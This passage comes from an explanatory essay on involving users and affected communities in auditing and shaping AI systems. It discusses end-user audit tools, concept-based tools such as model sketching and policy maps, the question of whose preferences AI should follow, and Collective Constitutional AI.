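User testimony sometimes changed a product. One practitioner's team was building a model to predict who would donate to an institution. After talking to past donors from minority backgrounds, the team realised that its database favoured privileged groups, and it changed how it framed the problem and developed its models. Five of the 12 practitioners gathered users' accounts partly to persuade colleagues. One found that business owners responded much more readily to users' bad experiences than to a data scientist's graphs.

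More often, the practitioners described obstacles. Eight said that companies would realistically put some users' complaints ahead of others'. One said that if researchers from a major institute and a single community-college user both raised concerns, the business team would have to put the researchers first. This practitioner said it was "all about [the] yelling power of the users". Another said that business teams sometimes ignored reports from people outside the product's target audience, and feared that the company was taking part in "ethics-washing", which is close to the critics' own charge.

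The demand for numbers makes this worse. All 12 practitioners said they needed clear metrics to persuade managers and colleagues, but counting reports can hide the most important one. A practitioner who had asked crowd workers to find offensive sentences said that a lone objector may have noticed something everyone else missed. Another needed large-scale data to get a study of marginalised communities approved, but had none because the company had never thought of those communities as users. IndieLabel might help because it turns one person's opinion into a pattern across thousands of comments, but a manager could still dismiss that pattern as one person's opinion.

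One of the companies began user audits because of bad publicity, but six practitioners worried that audits would generate more of it. One of them described users who had posted the worst outputs they could find on social media instead of reporting them to the company. Fear of bad publicity can therefore lead a company to start audits and also to keep them private. As a compromise, Deng and colleagues suggest adopting a practice from computer security, where researchers often report a flaw confidentially and publish it if the company fails to fix it by a deadline. This would give user auditors some leverage and developers time to act.

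These practitioners were enthusiasts, all based in the United States and mostly at large companies. Deng and colleagues probably heard from teams more receptive than most, which makes the obstacles they describe more significant.

More recent tools have improved the reports, but it remains to be shown that companies act on them. WeAudit, which Deng (2025) developed with colleagues, helps users investigate AI alone and together. The evaluation involved 45 users and ten industry practitioners. The practitioners found the resulting reports actionable and could imagine using the tool, which is encouraging but does not commit them to fixing the problems reported. Users may also need help deciding what to ask for. *Beyond Bias Detection*, a study of community auditors, found that people who recognised a bias did not necessarily make fixing it a design priority.

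Chatbots are harder to audit than toxicity classifiers because only the user knows what a conversation was meant to achieve. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser extension that links a ChatGPT conversation to the user's purpose and their account of how it went. In a two-week pilot, 26 students submitted 206 reports, of which the researchers could analyse 194. Average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5, but the students' accounts showed that 23.1% of the conversations had failed. One student rated a conversation 4 out of 5 while noting that about a tenth of the answers were inaccurate. A developer who saw only the rating would have counted that conversation as a success. The students chose which conversations to report, so the failure rate may not hold for ChatGPT use in general. Ojewale and colleagues add that such an audit will last only if the community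 has the standing to act on what it finds, which software cannot provide.

Some communities may want a different kind of audit. Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, held four design workshops with 22 public school educators in Hawai'i, where schools must teach Hawaiian language and culture. The educators wanted tools that would flag problematic output, show whether an answer reflected Western narratives or Native Hawaiian experience, and trace the genealogy of its sources, a practice central to Hawaiian culture. Zhao and colleagues conclude that auditing should be a community process and that people who design audits should reconsider what audits are for. A teacher could use such a tool to teach students to question a chatbot's account of Captain Cook. That lesson would be worthwhile even if the developer never saw the audit, but the chatbot would keep giving everyone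 else the same account.

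## Concept-based tools and the question of who holds them

An end-user audit starts from a finished model, and the auditor has to persuade someone else to change it. Lam has also worked on tools that let people shape a model directly by naming the concepts it should take into account. A concept here is an idea expressed in plain words, such as "sarcasm" or "medical advice", that a model can score or act on.

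Practitioners who wanted a classifier to account for sarcasm used to have to collect labelled examples or write code to detect it. Large pretrained models can now produce a rough score from the word "sarcasm" alone. The work then requires knowing which ideas matter, and someone from a community targeted by a slur may know that better than an engineer.

Concepts also make a model easier to argue with. Take the earlier joke with the slur. Suppose a classifier scores each comment 1 or 0 for "slur" and for "joke", calculates

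0.8 × slur − 0.4 × joke,

and removes any comment that reaches 0.5. A slur without a joke scores 0.8 and comes down, while the joke scores 0.4 and stays up. With a weight of −0.2 on "joke", it would score 0.6 and come down too. The two outvoted annotators could see which number decides their case without knowing how anyone trains a classifier. But they can change the number only if somebody gives them the tool.

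### Model sketching

*Model Sketching* (Lam, Freitas and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that works much like this. The user types a concept and chooses the text or images to apply it to. The language model GPT-3 labels each text as fitting the concept or not, while a model called CLIP measures how closely each image matches it. A simple statistical model, by default a linear regression, then weights the concepts to reproduce a set of human ratings as closely as possible. The user looks at the model's mistakes, changes the concepts and tries again. The resulting sketch is a quick way to explore which concepts a model should use before anyone spends months building it.

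Seventeen machine learning practitioners, recruited through university mailing lists and contacts in the AI industry, tried the tool. Their task was to decide which memes a social media site should remove. Each rated 40 memes beforehand, so they were modelling their own judgement. At first they planned in terms of network architectures and performance metrics, but after using the tool they talked more about kinds of harm. They wrote roughly 12 concepts each, and after 20 to 30 minutes 14 of the 17 were satisfied with their models.

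But for three-quarters of the memes, at least one participant disagreed with the majority about whether to remove it. A practitioner can be satisfied with a sketch that a colleague would reject, and the tool offers no way to settle the disagreement.

Lam and colleagues also compared sketches with the best published models. On film reviews, a sketch judged whether the review was favourable with 91% accuracy, against 93% for the best model. On toxic comments rated from 0 to 4, its mean absolute error was 1.39, against 0.90 for the published model. (Jury learning reached 0.61 on ratings from the same dataset.) On hateful memes, its ROC AUC was 0.584, close to chance, against 0.845 for the best model. Memes are hard partly for a technical reason, since a harmless caption and a harmless picture can be hateful together. Still, sketches came close to the best model only on film reviews, where people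 mostly agree, and did badly on the two tasks where people argue about what to remove.

Using plain words also creates a problem, because the pretrained model determines what they mean. Someone who types "racism" gets GPT-3's notion of racism, which may differ from their own. They can reword the concept, but participants often abandoned an idea when their first wording failed because they assumed the model couldn't understand it.

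The tool is a Python package, so using it takes some programming. Several participants thought that end users and experts in other fields could build sketches too. Lam and colleagues suggest the same but leave it to future work. *Concept Induction* (Lam, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) introduces LLooM, a tool for data analysts that uses language models to find concepts in large collections of text and write an explicit test for each.

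### Policy maps

A chat model can write about almost anything, so nobody can list in advance every answer it ought to avoid. In *Policy Maps*, Lam, Bigham and colleagues (2025) compare the problem to mapmaking, where a useful map leaves out most of the terrain. A policy map starts from cases, examples of what people asked and how the model replied. Concepts group the cases, and if-then rules specify how the model should handle them.

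Suppose a user asks how to sleep better, and the model recommends a supplement in the tone of an advertisement. A practitioner who finds this case can create the concept "Medical Advice", defined as text that advises on a medication, supplement, procedure or diagnosis. The practitioner adds a second concept, "Endorsement", and writes a rule that the paper uses as its example:

IF Medical Advice AND Endorsement, THEN SUPPRESS Endorsement AND ADD Source Attribution.

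The model should now give the advice without the sales pitch and say where the advice comes from. The rule doesn't apply to ordinary medical advice or to praise for a film. The practitioner can test the rule on other cases, see which ones it applies to, and revise the definitions.

Lam did this work at Apple, where 12 of the company's AI safety experts tried the tool for an hour. They wrote rules for an imaginary feature that summarises emails and text messages, using 400 messages that testers had written to provoke bad summaries. Eleven of the 12 found the tool helpful for writing policy, and together they wrote 24 rules. One participant realised that a summary shouldn't hide a threat of violence from the person being threatened, and wrote a rule to show such messages with a warning.

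Two of the experts independently created a concept called "bullying". One defined it as abuse directed at someone with the goal of making them feel bad, and the other as content that affects the user's mental health. A cruel joke that the sender meant kindly may count as bullying under the second definition but not the first. Written definitions reveal such a disagreement, which a shared label would have hidden. But both definitions came from Apple staff, and nobody asked people who had been bullied.

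The researchers checked 300 of the software's classifications across ten concepts that participants had written, and found that 85.8% were correct. The classifier missed almost nothing, but on average about a third of the cases it assigned to a concept didn't belong there. A practitioner who reviews the matches can discard those cases, but a rule that automatically blocked every match would block many harmless messages. One researcher judged which classifications were correct, and the participants who wrote the concepts might have interpreted them differently.

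The researchers then tested whether the model could suppress concepts that participants wanted removed, such as name-calling or bias about disputed territories. The unwanted concept appeared in 72% of the original summaries and still appeared in 31% after they trained the model on five corrected examples. One original summary stated that the Falkland Islands are considered part of Argentina, while the corrected version reported only that the sender had discussed Argentina's claim. The researchers checked whether each concept was still present using the same language model that the tool uses to classify cases, so people might have counted differently, but the drop is large enough that some of it is surely real.

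People outside the company appear only in a scenario that Lam and colleagues label as fictional. In it, outside stakeholders review a policy map, look for gaps that matter to their communities and propose new rules, "if teams are willing". Lam and colleagues also suggest that communities could one day write their own maps. The design would allow this, since writing a rule takes knowledge of the subject more than technical skill, but no company would have to accept the rules.

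### Just-in-time objectives

Lam's most recent tool gives control to ordinary users by requiring very little effort from them. The system in *Just-In-Time Objectives* (Lam, Guo and colleagues, 2026) takes a screenshot of what someone is working on and infers a goal, such as "clarify the abstract's research contribution". It adds this goal to the model's instructions, generates several responses and uses the goal again to pick the best. The user can edit or replace the goal.

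The researchers showed each participant two outputs based on their own screenshot. The same model produced both, but it was given the inferred goal for only one. The paper reports the win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the version with the goal, so 50% would mean no preference. Among 14 people, the win rate was 86% for suggested experts to consult, 73% for designs of new software tools and 71% for feedback. Among 205 people recruited online, the figures were 71%, 66% and 66%. In the larger study, which gives the better estimate of the benefit, people preferred the tailored output about twice as often as the standard one.

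Those 205 people also chose their most important goal from three that the system had inferred, or wrote their own, and they picked one of the three 98% of the time. This is limited evidence that the system inferred goals accurately, because choosing from a list is easier than writing, and the system's top-ranked guess was the favourite in only 43% of cases. In a separate study, Lam and colleagues noticed that people quickly accepted a suggested goal unless it was clearly wrong, and they warn that the system might steer users towards goals that suit a language model. The advertising experiment raised a similar problem, since people warmed to whatever they were shown.

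The paper acknowledges that the developer still decides what kind of system to build. The bigger limit for Lam's wider argument is that each objective belongs to one user. If a manager has 200 job applications on the screen, the system might correctly infer that the manager wants a shortlist of five by lunchtime and help produce one. The other 195 applicants have a great deal at stake in how it does so, but they aren't using the system, and nothing on the screen shows what they would object to.

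### Whose preferences AI should follow

One answer is that the system should follow the manager's preferences, because the manager is using it. This works well for a person editing their own essay, since it respects their choices and doesn't require a group decision. The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) explains in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* why it can't be the whole answer. People sometimes want things that harm others, and they can also misjudge their own interests or learn to want less because they have little. A system that follows instructions more accurately would still have these problems.

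A second answer is to count the preferences of everyone affected. This includes the applicants, but all 200 of them want the job, and adding up their wishes doesn't show how to rank them fairly. The sum is more informative for content moderation, where it can show how many people a slur hurts and how badly. But adding up preferences still requires a rule for weighing a few people's distress against many people's mild amusement, and the earlier example of five jurors showed that reasonable rules can give opposite results.

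Gabriel prefers to look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could each accept as fair. He considers several ways to find them, including starting from values that already have wide agreement, such as human rights, and combining people's views by voting. Another is John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose rules without knowing what position they will occupy. Someone who didn't know whether they would be the manager or an applicant would probably want the software to ignore irrelevant details and allow appeals.

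Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, go further and argue that preferences are the wrong target. A preference shows what somebody would choose but not why, and people's values can't always be put on a single scale. They propose that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the role should negotiate those standards. We already hold people to the standards of their roles. A good recruiter, for example, serves the employer but doesn't lie to applicants, even if the employer would prefer it.

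This is the most convincing of the three answers for decisions that affect other people, because employers and applicants can accept the same standard while wanting different outcomes. Its weakness is that a company can work out which norms people could agree on without asking whether they do agree. If affected people do negotiate, somebody has to invite them, and those with more money or time will bargain better. The proposal therefore needs a real negotiation process and a way to identify who is missing from it.

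### People whom the data omit

Developers learn what people want from chat logs and annotators' ratings, and both come mostly from people who already use chatbots. *Attention to Non-Adopters* (Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues, 2025), which Lam co-wrote, cites a June 2025 survey in which 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT. When the researchers asked 500 American crowdworkers, fewer than 5% had never used a chat model. The gap is very wide, even though the two questions differ slightly and the national figure has probably fallen since.

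The researchers interviewed 23 people who rarely or never used chatbots, and surveyed 136 such people alongside 94 regular users. Many interviewees weren't opposed to AI but found new technology hard to learn and had nobody to teach them. In the survey, non-adopters were over four times as likely as regular users to put physical tasks among their top three priorities, and 60% more likely to include caring for others. Regular users gave more weight to writing and creative work, which AI researchers already test heavily.

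Zhou and colleagues suggest using jury learning to give non-adopters' ratings more weight, but this helps less when few of the annotators are non-adopters. If 25 of 500 annotators have never used a chatbot and must represent 66% of the population, each one's ratings must count about 37 times as much as a user's. By a standard survey formula, the weighted sample is about as informative as 57 people chosen at random. These 25 also earn money online, so they may have little in common with someone who struggles to book a dentist's appointment on a website. Recruiting non-adopters directly, which Zhou and colleagues also recommend, would work better.

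The paper mainly treats non-adopters as people who might use chatbots if chatbots served them better. That is a good reason to ask what they need, but it doesn't cover the job applicant, who may not want to use the software that ranks applications but still wants a say in how it works.

### A value that researchers chose

Most social media feeds favour posts that people are likely to click on or share, and these can make supporters of rival parties dislike each other more. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2024) ranked posts by a social value instead of users' apparent preferences. Two researchers scored 405 political Facebook posts on eight measures from political science, including support for partisan violence and distrust of other people. The higher a post's total, the more they expected it to promote anti-democratic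 attitudes.

They randomly assigned 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans to seven groups. Six groups read 60 posts each, in feeds that differed in how they ordered or filtered the posts, and the seventh saw no feed. Afterwards, participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Moving high-scoring posts to the bottom reduced animosity by about 5 points compared with a feed ranked by engagement. That estimate is imprecise, with a range of roughly 1 to 9 points, but a second experiment with 558 people found a similar drop, including when GPT-4 scored the posts. Participants were no less satisfied with the new feed and spent about as long on it.

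A feed that showed the newest posts first did just as well, so the benefit may come more from dropping engagement ranking than from the value that replaced it. The researchers measured feelings only right after a single session, and the new ranking didn't change support for undemocratic practices.

The study shows that what people click on is a poor guide to what they will be content with, but not that they would have chosen this value. Jia and colleagues call their approach "top-down" and accept that it doesn't settle who should decide which values a feed promotes. Their scoring guide counted emotion and exaggeration towards a higher score, although, as they point out, anger can be a proper response to injustice. People protesting against mistreatment might therefore have wanted a different guide.

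### Principles written by the public

In 2023, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project tried the opposite approach. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI*. About 1,000 American adults proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals. The organisers turned the most widely supported proposals into a "constitution", a written set of principles for training a model. They then trained one model on it and another on principles Anthropic had written.

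The two constitutions overlapped by about half, and the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in tests. It also did about as well in language and mathematics, which removes one excuse for not involving the public.

The voting software sorted participants into two groups with different opinions, and the organisers favoured proposals that both groups supported. Apart from a small correction, they measured this support by multiplying the share who agreed in each group. A proposal with 95% support in one group and 50% in the other scores 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475. One with 70% in both scores 0.49 and ranks higher, although its average support is lower. This stops one group from dictating to the other, but it also excludes proposals that divide them, such as one that AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised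 communities. The process gave the public a voice but left the most divisive questions unanswered, whereas in the feed study two researchers could impose an answer to a divisive question.

The organisers also chose the voting rule, removed some proposals and edited others into usable principles. The participants were a cross-section of Americans, which is not the same group as the people affected by a particular model's decisions. Anthropic later added one principle from the research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

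Companies still write these documents in 2026. Anthropic's staff wrote the constitution that the company published in January, with comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models. OpenAI writes an equivalent, the Model Spec. In 2025 the company asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, then adopted some of the changes their answers suggested and rejected others.
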